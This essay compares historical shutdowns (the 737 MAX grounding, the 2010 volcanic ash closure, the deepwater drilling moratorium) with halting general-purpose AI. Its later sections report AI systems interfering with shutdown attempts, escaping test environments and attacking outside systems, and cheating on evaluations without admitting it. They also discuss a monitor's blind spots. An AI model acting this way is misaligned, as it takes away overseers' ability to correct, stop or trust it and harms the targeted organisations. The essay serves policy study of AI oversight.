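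The MAX grounding cost $30 million a day, so after about five months it had cost more than the ash closure. It could last that long partly because airlines replaced the few hundred grounded aircraft with older ones, and most passengers hardly noticed. Regulators were under far more pressure to find a way to reopen when the ash closure stopped four-fifths of Europe's flights.

A short halt also lets people postpone trips. Oxford Economics estimated that airlines would recover about $420 million of their $2.6 billion in lost fares when passengers took delayed trips. Stranded travellers spent $1.6 billion on expenses such as hotels and meals, which offset some of the tourism spending that destinations lost.

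The daily cost would probably have risen if the closure had lasted a month. BMW and Nissan had already suspended production at some plants because they had run out of parts that normally came by air. Exporters estimated that Kenyan growers were losing $3 million a day. The Middle East and Africa together lost 1.8% of a week's output, a larger share than Europe lost, although the ash was thousands of kilometres away.

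### When to prolong a halt

Once a technology is off, keeping it off for another day is worthwhile if

**p × D + L > C**

Here *p* is the chance that running the technology that day would cause a disaster, and *D* is the cost of that disaster. *L* is the value of what people would learn by waiting another day, and *C* is the cost of halting for another day.

Spreading Boeing's $18.4 billion cost evenly over the 616 days of the US grounding gives a *C* of about $30 million a day for the 737 MAX. If we leave out *L*, *C* divided by *p* is the minimum a crash would have to cost to justify the grounding.

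| Estimate of the risk | Chance of a crash per day, with 387 aircraft flying | Grounding pays if a crash costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| FAA staff, December 2018 | 1 in 9,000 | $270 billion |
| The same, if one crew in ten failed to respond in time | 1 in 900 | $27 billion |
| An FAA engineer's preliminary estimate, March 2019 | 1 in 210 | $6 billion |
| The observed crash rate | 1 in 130 | $4 billion |

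The first row uses the FAA's projection of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The last row uses the two actual crashes. Judging by deliveries, the fleet had accumulated roughly 270 aircraft-years since entering service in May 2017.

The crashes killed an average of 173 people each. American transport officials valued a prevented death at about $10 million at the time, so a third crash would have cost around $2 billion, including the aircraft. If only these losses are counted, the grounding was not justified even at the observed crash rate.

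But $30 million is too high for *C*, because Boeing's total includes repairs and claims that it would have paid for anyway. If only half the total came from the grounding, the last threshold falls to about $2 billion. The cost of a third crash should also include the grounding that would have followed it, which brings *D* to around $20 billion. Grounding the aircraft is then clearly the better choice under the observed rate and the engineer's estimate, but flying is still better under the FAA's 2018 estimate.

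The highest and lowest estimates of risk differ by a factor of about 70, so the answer depends mostly on which estimate people believe. Two crashes are also a very small sample, so the true rate could plausibly have been an eighth of the observed one. In that case, the threshold would be about $30 billion and the decision much closer.

The same calculation for Japan's reactors gives a threshold of more than $1.1 trillion, assuming 40 idle reactors and one Fukushima-scale accident for every 1,500 years of operation. Official estimates of Fukushima's cost are well below that, but an accident that forced the evacuation of Tokyo might cost more than the threshold.

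Waiting has value only if someone uses the time to learn something that could change the decision. If nobody is investigating or repairing anything during a halt, *L* is zero. During the MAX grounding, engineers found further faults in the flight computers and wiring.

The rule leaves out public trust, which is hard to price. If a regulator lets an aircraft fly and it crashes again, passengers may avoid other aircraft too, and foreign regulators may stop relying on that regulator's judgement. The rule also doesn't account for who bears each loss. Boeing and the airlines paid for the grounding, while passengers and crews would have died in a crash, so a company applying the rule has a reason to choose a low estimate of the risk.

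### The ash closure of 2010

Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, began sending up large plumes of ash on 14 April 2010. Under international guidance, pilots were supposed to avoid ash at any concentration. The rule depended on their being able to fly around it, which they usually can because most eruptions affect quiet airspace. But this ash spread over some of the busiest airspace in the world. The year before, the British government had dropped volcanic eruptions from its assessment of major risks, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

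Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, stopped handling flights in contaminated airspace at midday on 15 April, and other countries followed as the ash drifted. By 18 April, Europe had only about 5,000 flights a day, down from 25,000.

On 16 April the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's safety regulator, began a series of international conference calls with almost 100 organisations to find out whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly more ash, according to its *A history of ash and aviation*. But engine makers had said their engines should not be exposed to any ash, as CAPA's *CAA update on volcanic ash situation* (2010) reports. The makers wanted more data before they would agree to a different limit.

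Airlines wanted a faster decision on whether it was safe to fly. On 18 April the chief executive of British Airways, Willie Walsh, took a two-hour test flight, after which no damage was found to the aircraft, and the airline called for an end to the flight restrictions. MyJoyOnline also reported a diplomat's claim that several NATO fighters had flown through the volcanic ash and returned with glass-like deposits in their engines. One undamaged airliner was weak evidence that flying was safe, since it might have missed the densest ash. Flights carrying instruments were more useful because they measured how much ash was in the air.

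On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into three zones by ash density, although the engine makers still hadn't agreed on a limit. The next day the CAA's board set a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. British airspace reopened at ten that night, with extra inspections of engines and airframes between flights. Nine engine makers publicly supported the limit.

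The CAA's chief executive, Andrew Haines, denied that airlines had pushed him into reopening the airspace. In CAPA's *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* (2010), he said the regulator had led the research and achieved "what often takes years in 96 hours." The timing supports him, since the conference calls began two days before Walsh's flight. But the cost of the closure gave engine makers a reason to work out a safe limit for ash. They had little reason to do so when pilots could simply fly around it.

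The closure was probably justified at first and too strict by the end. It cost about $47,000 per cancelled flight. If a crash would have cost $2 billion, the closure was worth the money only if flying would have caused at least one crash in about 40,000 flights. Regulators could not rule that out on the first day, but it looked much less likely once they had measured the ash and the engine makers had accepted a limit.

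Ash exceeded the new limit in early May, and airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again. Later that month the CAA opened some areas of denser ash to airlines that could present a safety case with the manufacturers' agreement. Walsh still called the latest restrictions "a gross over-reaction to a very minor risk," according to Capital FM's *New rules bring hope for airlines* (2010). When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in 2011, regulators used the zones and the disruption lasted only a few days.

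### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On the day British airspace reopened, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. On 28 May the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month halt to drilling new wells in water more than 500 feet deep, which stopped work on 33 rigs. Wells already producing oil kept running.

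Salazar already had the authority to order a moratorium under a federal law that lets his department suspend offshore work that threatens serious harm. His department's safety report said that seven outside experts had reviewed its recommendations, but they had not reviewed the moratorium he ordered. The draft they saw proposed halting only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. The Los Angeles Times article *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading* (2010) reports that the department's inspector general traced the false impression to an edit by the White House.

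Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued along with other companies. On 22 June, Martin Feldman, a federal judge in Louisiana, blocked the moratorium (*Order and Reasons*, 2010). He found that officials had not explained why they chose 500 feet or why one rig's failure made the other 33 dangerous. Most of those rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Officials also seemed not to have considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

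Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the moratorium. He said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but not other airliners because every MAX had the same software. The rigs covered by the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium belonged to different companies and had less in common, but they all depended on blowout preventers, devices that seal a well in an emergency. In one study, the preventers' cutting blades failed to cut through pipe on three of six tested rigs. Judge Martin Feldman did not see how this supported a ban on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet.

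The government had a better argument for a blanket halt. Its spill-response equipment and staff were busy at BP's well, so it might not have been able to handle a second blowout, even on a well-run rig. Officials gave this argument little emphasis in May. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* argued that Feldman had nevertheless ignored the emergency and the law's emphasis on preventing harm in his ruling.

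The ruling left no valid order in force, but the threat of another one kept the rigs idle. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and one of his officials repeated this to the industry six days later. Companies had little reason to pay for restarting a rig that they might soon have to stop again. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, because the government had not shown that any drilling was about to resume.

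Salazar issued the second moratorium on 12 July. He now said that companies had to show they could respond to a spill, officials needed to find out what equipment could contain a blowout, and investigators were still working out what had caused the first one. The order would end on 30 November, or earlier if drilling became safe, according to the Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*. It covered rigs based on their equipment instead of water depth, but stopped essentially the same work as the first moratorium.

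Feldman held the department in contempt and later awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. An appeals court reversed both decisions in 2013. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013) held that the injunction had barred officials from enforcing the first moratorium but not from issuing a new one. The companies' lawsuit forced the government to explain the halt better but did not stop it, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the second moratorium was lawful.

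Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. The Interior Department's *Decision Memorandum* lists his conditions for new drilling. Companies had to follow new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and their chief executives had to certify that they had done so. The companies also had to guarantee quick access to equipment for containing a blowout, although the department had not yet finished setting up a way to enforce this. Inspectors would check each operation before drilling resumed.

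The department approved the first deepwater permit under the new standards on 28 February 2011, nine months after the first moratorium began. The permit let Noble Energy resume drilling a well it had abandoned the previous June. Officials had promised the first permits by the end of 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium," according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*.

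The Interior Department's initial forecast that the drilling moratorium would temporarily eliminate up to 23,000 jobs was probably too high. On 16 September, a government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium on the Gulf* (2010), lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000. Earlier studies had assumed that drilling companies would dismiss all their idle workers, but the companies kept most of them. The moratorium's end date probably made that easier. Days later, a university economist criticised the report for not disclosing its survey methods and put the loss at more than 19,500 jobs, according to *New Study* (2010) from API, the oil industry's trade association.

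Even the government's lower estimate may be too high. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on deepwater drilling rose by 0.7% between April and July, about the same as in the whole country. *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* also found a net gain in jobs and wages in the state's oil-producing parishes. But clean-up spending created work there at the same time and could have hidden some of the losses.

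### Four kinds of restart rule

| Restart rule | Examples | Who has to show what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The Sky Shield exercises, the drilling moratorium | The government, that a longer halt is necessary | The danger may not end on that date |
| A proven repair | The 737 MAX, Claude Fable 5 | The maker, that it has fixed the known fault | Other faults may remain |
| A new safety standard | Flights through ash, deepwater drilling, Japan's reactors | Each operator, that it meets the standard | Approval can take years |
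| Local consent | Japan's reactors | The operator and national government, whatever local leaders ask for | No amount of evidence guarantees a yes |

Officials often combine these rules, and the halt then lasts until the slowest one is met. The halt on deepwater drilling had both an end date and a new standard, and companies were still waiting for permits three months after the original end date. Japan's reactors needed both the regulator's approval and local consent to restart.

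A halt usually shifts the burden of proof to the company. The FAA wanted evidence of danger before it would ground the 737 MAX, but once the aircraft was grounded, Boeing had to show that it was safe before it could fly again. This shift lengthens halts, but it also gives companies a strong reason to look for faults.

The ash closure was different because the zero-ash rule already required airlines to stay on the ground unless someone could prove that flying was safe. The airlines couldn't prove it themselves because only the engine makers knew enough about the engines. KLM argued that the authorities should have measured the ash before closing the airspace, which would have put the burden of proof on the authorities. In the drilling case, Feldman put that burden on the government, which produced a fuller explanation within three weeks.

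Pressure to restart has had good and bad results. Samsung began replacing its recalled phones within weeks, and some of the replacements caught fire. Johnson & Johnson brought back Tylenol in capsules that people could still pull apart, and another customer died in 1986. In the ash case, pressure helped replace an impractical rule with a workable one, and the CAA's history mentions no accident under the new limits.

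The cases differed in who judged the evidence. The airlines wanted to fly, but the engine makers, who would have shared the blame if an engine had failed, had to agree on how much ash was safe. Samsung stood to gain from new sales and was the main judge of whether its new batteries were safe. The MAX falls between the two. Boeing supplied much of the evidence and, according to a Senate inquiry, improperly influenced some tests, but foreign regulators checked the FAA's work before letting the aircraft return.

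The pressure to end a halt also depends on whom it harms and how visible the harm is. Airlines were losing up to $400 million a day during the 2010 airspace closure, and British airspace reopened within six days. Japan's nuclear shutdown cost over $80 million a day for years, but millions of electricity customers shared that cost. The shutdown probably harmed older people most, and few of them would have known that it was a cause of the harm.

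## How halting general-purpose AI differs from grounding a fleet

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it knew roughly how many there were and which airlines flew them. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI models. This is one of seven differences between grounding aircraft and halting general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. Some of these differences matter much more than others, and in a few respects AI is easier to stop.

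### Copies that no authority can list

Every airliner has a registration number, and the country that issued it knows who operates the aircraft. No register lists the copies of an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them, and outsiders may never learn that a copy exists.

Some earlier halts also involved products that nobody could list. But people who had heard about the cyanide in Tylenol had a strong reason not to take it, and Samsung could send reminders and software updates to each phone. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies. Someone who finds a downloaded model useful may also see little reason to delete it if the danger falls on other people.

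Governments could look for the hardware instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would search for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

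These limits would make it very hard to train a leading model in secret, but running a trained model takes much less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model released in 2025, fits on a single H100 chip. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that training it took about five times as much computation as their agreement would allow. Someone could therefore keep running such a model on one chip in an office, even though training it again would be illegal.

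Barnett and colleagues hope governments could leave personal computers alone, but accept that this might not be possible once sufficiently advanced models have spread. Publishers of model weights also cannot rely on built-in safeguards, because nobody yet has a dependable way to stop people from retraining a downloaded model for dangerous uses.

After release, a government could still order websites to remove the model and forbid companies to offer it as a service. These orders would probably end most ordinary use, since most people run AI on someone else's computers. They might be enough if the harm came from millions of people using the model, but they would do little to stop a single capable attacker.

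### Deciding which models to stop

The FAA could ground the MAX and leave other airliners flying because only the MAX had the faulty version of MCAS. AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one may well exist in others. According to Perez, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it.

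When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer, it also found three incidents in which its models had got out of badly isolated test environments, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

If a flaw comes from a common training method, halting one company's model leaves other models with the same flaw in use. Halting every model would remove the most convenient fallback, which is another company's model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated.

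After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, officials faced a similar choice about how much to halt, and a judge blocked their drilling moratorium because they had not justified its breadth. Samsung's first Galaxy Note 7 recall was too narrow because it covered only one supplier's batteries.

A compromise would be to halt the suspect model immediately and give other developers a few days to show that theirs lack the same fault. This requires a test, which may be quick to devise if the fault is specific. Anthropic took less than three weeks to check eight other models for the abilities described in Amazon's report. A test for a general tendency to deceive would be much harder to design, and a deceptive model might pass it.

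A single model can also be part of many products. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes what turning off GPT-4 in late 2023 would have required. OpenAI would have had to stop ChatGPT and several services for software developers, running in data centres around the world. Microsoft also ran the model on its own systems, and both companies probably had uncatalogued experimental copies.

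A company can reverse even a simple shutdown by accident. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had manipulated it into posting objectionable messages. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing.

Good records would solve most of this problem for hosted models. In June 2026, Anthropic took only hours to withdraw two models, even though customers also used them through its cloud partners. Developers can list every system that runs a model and rehearse turning them all off. Customers also need a list of the models they rely on, since a hospital, for example, may not know which model its software supplier uses.

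### Fallbacks that may no longer exist

Airlines replaced the MAX with older aircraft, and Japan restarted old power plants. A company that comes to rely on AI may have less to go back to, because it may have dismissed the staff who did the work and scrapped their software. Hospitals that lost their computers could at least return to paper, though their patients seem to have fared worse.

People who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had an easier time because they could use another model. The "safe fallback" proposal introduced earlier would require AI companies to choose and test a replacement for each important use in advance, whether another model or something other than AI. They would also work out and test any changes to the format of requests needed for an older model.

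According to the proposal, this is similar to requiring hospitals to have backup power. Its reasoning is that companies will prepare too little if left alone, because they keep much of the profit from staying online while the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Some of the necessary technology is already in use. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Sending every request to the older model would take more computing power, but halting the newer one would free many of the chips needed.

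An older model is a good fallback when the danger comes from the newer model's greater abilities, such as skill at hacking. It is a poor fallback when both models have the same flaw, and no help if a government halts all advanced AI. Organisations would then need a way to work without AI and would have to practise it regularly.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* suggests making it clear that any advanced AI may be shut down, so people should not use it for critical systems. A warning alone would probably not be enough. A business that ignored it would save money until a shutdown came, and its dependence on the AI would then become an argument against ordering one. Of the seven differences, this one depends most on when people start preparing, because a fallback is easier to maintain while staff still know how to use it than to rebuild later.

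### Evidence that people can dispute or miss

A plane crash is public and undeniable, while a dangerous AI model may leave ambiguous evidence or none at all. Perez finds that institutions can stop systems once harm is visible. They are much weaker when many small harms add up, or when a catastrophe unfolds too fast for a court or agency to build a case.

Monitoring by developers may not fill the gap. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, each in ten trials, according to Axios. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If it had a 50% chance of catching any attack in each trial, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. The monitor evidently had blind spots, so giving it more chances would not have helped much. These attacks were specially designed, however, and ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch.

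Victims can miss the signs too. Two companies that Anthropic's models reached during the summer's tests did not notice until Anthropic told them.

But even in aviation, the evidence of danger was rarely conclusive. Regulators did not ground the MAX fleet after its first crash, or after the FAA projected more crashes. European authorities stopped flights in 2010 and 2019 before anyone had proved that flying was dangerous.

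Governments could agree on warning events that justify halting AI before anyone is hurt. A model escaping from its test environment would be an obvious choice. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after incidents that did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information, so at least one company has already acted on this sort of evidence.

An agreed list would also make it harder to keep putting off a decision. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. Managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable, and by the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, which tells this story, recommends giving the power to halt AI to an independent group, probably a government body. It compares the group's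 role to that of the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a failing rocket in flight.

The comparison with aviation fails if the first AI accident could be irreversible. When the second 737 MAX crashed, regulators knew what to suspect because they had learned from the first crash. People who expect an AI catastrophe to be much larger than a plane crash cannot plan to learn from one, so they would have to accept more false alarms than aviation regulators do.

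### Systems that resist a shutdown

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent might act to avoid being shut down. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a security test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Perez cites research in which some leading models interfered with attempts to shut them down in controlled tests.

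There are theoretical reasons to expect this, since a system pursuing almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. Perez describes a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Patience makes an agent more useful but can also strengthen this incentive.

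Penalising disobedience may not solve the problem. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that no finite penalty can guarantee that an agent will obey a shutdown command, because a large enough reward for finishing the task would outweigh the penalty. The designer has to rank the command above every other goal. Experience also suggests that penalties have limits. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's training already penalised escapes when another agent got around network restrictions in September 2026.

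Perez thinks halting AI is different from earlier shutdowns because the machine itself can act against the stop. In earlier shutdowns, people resisted. The hijackers of United 93 ignored the order to land, and some private pilots gave false callsigns to get around the restrictions after 11 September. Even when Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, managers and engineers had arranged it.

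For now, the people who run a hosted model control the computers it depends on. They don't need an agent's cooperation to cut its power or revoke the passwords it needs. Perez concludes from the theory that if nobody can guarantee an agent will accept a shutdown, regulators should limit what it can do beforehand and require controls that work from outside the agent.

The July attack does not show that these controls would fail. The agents had escaped confinement, but that is different from surviving an attempt to turn them off, and Hugging Face did stop them. An agent that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to stop, because it would be resisting shutdown and its developer would have no list of the copies. The ability to do this would also be a good reason to halt an agent, so halting may be most difficult in the cases where it is most needed.

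### Rivalry between companies and countries

In March 2019, each country that banned the Boeing 737 MAX made it easier for the next to follow. A country that halted AI development, by contrast, might expect its rivals to carry on and overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, they think the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

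President Trump has made the same argument against slowing down. In September 2026 he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That week he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on keeping the technology safe.

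The 2019 grounding was easier for most countries because they were banning an American aircraft. The United States, where Boeing is based, was the last major country to act. Italy's order against ChatGPT fits this pattern, since OpenAI is an American company.

In June 2026, the US government ordered a halt to two of the most capable American models while Chinese companies were releasing their own. Rivalry did not prevent a short halt to a service, even when the government imposing it had the most to lose. A halt of a few weeks uses up only a small part of a six-month lead, but a halt of several years would use up all of it, so the longer a halt is meant to last, the more it depends on an agreement between rivals.

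Such an agreement would also have to let each side check on the other. The draft by Scher and colleagues supports separate verification by the United States and China, because neither would trust the other's word. Aviation regulators had cooperated for decades and could see whether an airline was flying the MAX, while a secret training run would be much harder to detect.

### Stopping a service without stopping development

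Taking a model offline does not stop its developer from training the next one. Boeing likewise kept building the MAX for most of 2019, while regulators barred airlines from flying it. The finished aircraft did no harm in storage, but an AI model can do damage before its developer releases it, as an OpenAI model did in July during a test.

OpenAI has twice done the reverse, pausing development while keeping its products online. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). On 25 September it stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers kept working.

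OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," Condon reports. It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one. Customers barely notice a pause like this, so it is much easier to accept than a shutdown. But outsiders also can't easily check whether the pause is real, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether it had met its own condition for resuming. Samsung had similarly decided for itself that its replacement phones were safe.

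By then, many people in the industry were calling for slower development.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | An international capacity to slow automated AI development deliberately |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Evaluators working inside AI companies, and coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable |
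| November | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Industry-wide limits, with a common measure of capability |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each step |

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal the same day. Their quick agreement resembles how regulators followed one another in 2019, but endorsing a proposal is far easier than grounding a fleet. Perez points out that these proposals concern the pace of development and do not address how to stop a system already in use.

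The November proposals are the most specific about what to measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people should evolve over time, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

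In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls a threshold that moves whenever developers show enough safeguards a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that such a threshold is not a permanent limit. It could still slow development if an outsider judged the safeguards and sometimes refused, as the FAA did when it capped Boeing's MAX production in 2024.

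The choice of measure is also open to dispute. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so a company could stay within the limit and still produce a more dangerous model by giving it better tools or training it further on practical tasks.

OpenAI also says in its statement that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. Any limits would have to withstand both pressures.

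Scher and colleagues want a much stricter rule, based on the amount of computation used in training. Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². People could keep using existing AI applications. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether companies were training new models or running old ones. An amount of computation is harder to argue about than a safeguard, but better training methods will let developers build more capable models within the same limit, so authorities might have to keep lowering it. The agreement would also restrict research into such methods, and none of the groundings included a closely similar restriction.

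### Where AI is easier to stop

In the simplest case, only one company has to act to halt a hosted model, whereas 59 operators were flying the MAX in March 2019.

Cutting off access can take minutes once someone decides to do it, but the decision often takes longer. During OpenAI's September incident, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the training run two and a half hours after that, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). A new OpenAI rule should shorten such delays. Axios reports that responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default, as zero tolerance for volcanic ash did for European flights until 2010.

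A chatbot can stop mid-sentence without endangering anyone, whereas an airliner has to land first. This advantage shrinks when AI agents carry out long tasks, because if an agent stops halfway through moving a company's files or rearranging hospital appointments, someone has to work out what it had finished. Developers could let agents complete their current step, much as the FAA let MAX aircraft already in the air land as planned in 2019. That would be unwise if the agents were the danger, and in that case people would need another way to take over the work.

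A halted model is also easier to restart than a grounded fleet. A stored model does not deteriorate, while each grounded MAX needed repairs and a readiness flight before it could carry passengers. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the day after the government lifted its order. A developer can also keep testing a halted model on isolated computers and return it to a few users first. Because a mistaken halt is easier to reverse, officials can reasonably order one on weaker evidence if customers have a fallback.

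Hosted services also allow much narrower halts. A developer can block a type of request or a group of users and leave everything else running. In 2019 nobody could remotely switch off MCAS across the fleet and let the aircraft keep flying.

### Which differences matter most

| Difference | Effect on the comparison with a fleet | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copies | Defeats it for models already released | Deciding whether a model is safe to publish before releasing it |
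| Development continues | Defeats it if the aim is to prevent more capable models | A separate halt to training, with inspections |
| Resistance | Weakens it now and could defeat it later | Controls that do not need the model's cooperation |
| Rivalry | Weakens it, especially for long halts | An agreement that each side can verify |
| Disputed evidence | Weakens it | Agreed warning events and an independent decision-maker |
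| Shared faults and many products | Weakens it, though preparation can remove the problem of many products | Tests for specific faults, and a list of every system using a model |
| Missing fallbacks | Preparation can largely remove it | Tested alternatives that people keep using |

The first two differences matter most because better management of a service shutdown cannot remove them. Withdrawing a hosted model does not delete copies of another model on private computers or stop a training run elsewhere. The other differences mostly make a halt slower, more expensive or easier to dispute, and many of the historical shutdowns had the same problems.

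Resistance to shutdown is the hardest difference to rank. It would rank first if AI systems became able to copy themselves and run where their developers could not reach them. So far, agents have escaped from tests and interfered with shutdowns, but none is known to have survived a determined effort to turn it off.

Preparation is most useful if it comes early. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI chips soon because the task will get harder. They warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would need much more invasive measures. Barnett and Scher argue that people who disagree about whether to halt AI should still be able to agree on building the capacity to halt it.

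They may be too optimistic about that agreement. An inspection system that could stop AI worldwide would give governments considerable new power even if they never ordered a halt, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. Tested fallbacks and lists of where each model runs should meet less opposition, because companies need both to cope with ordinary outages.
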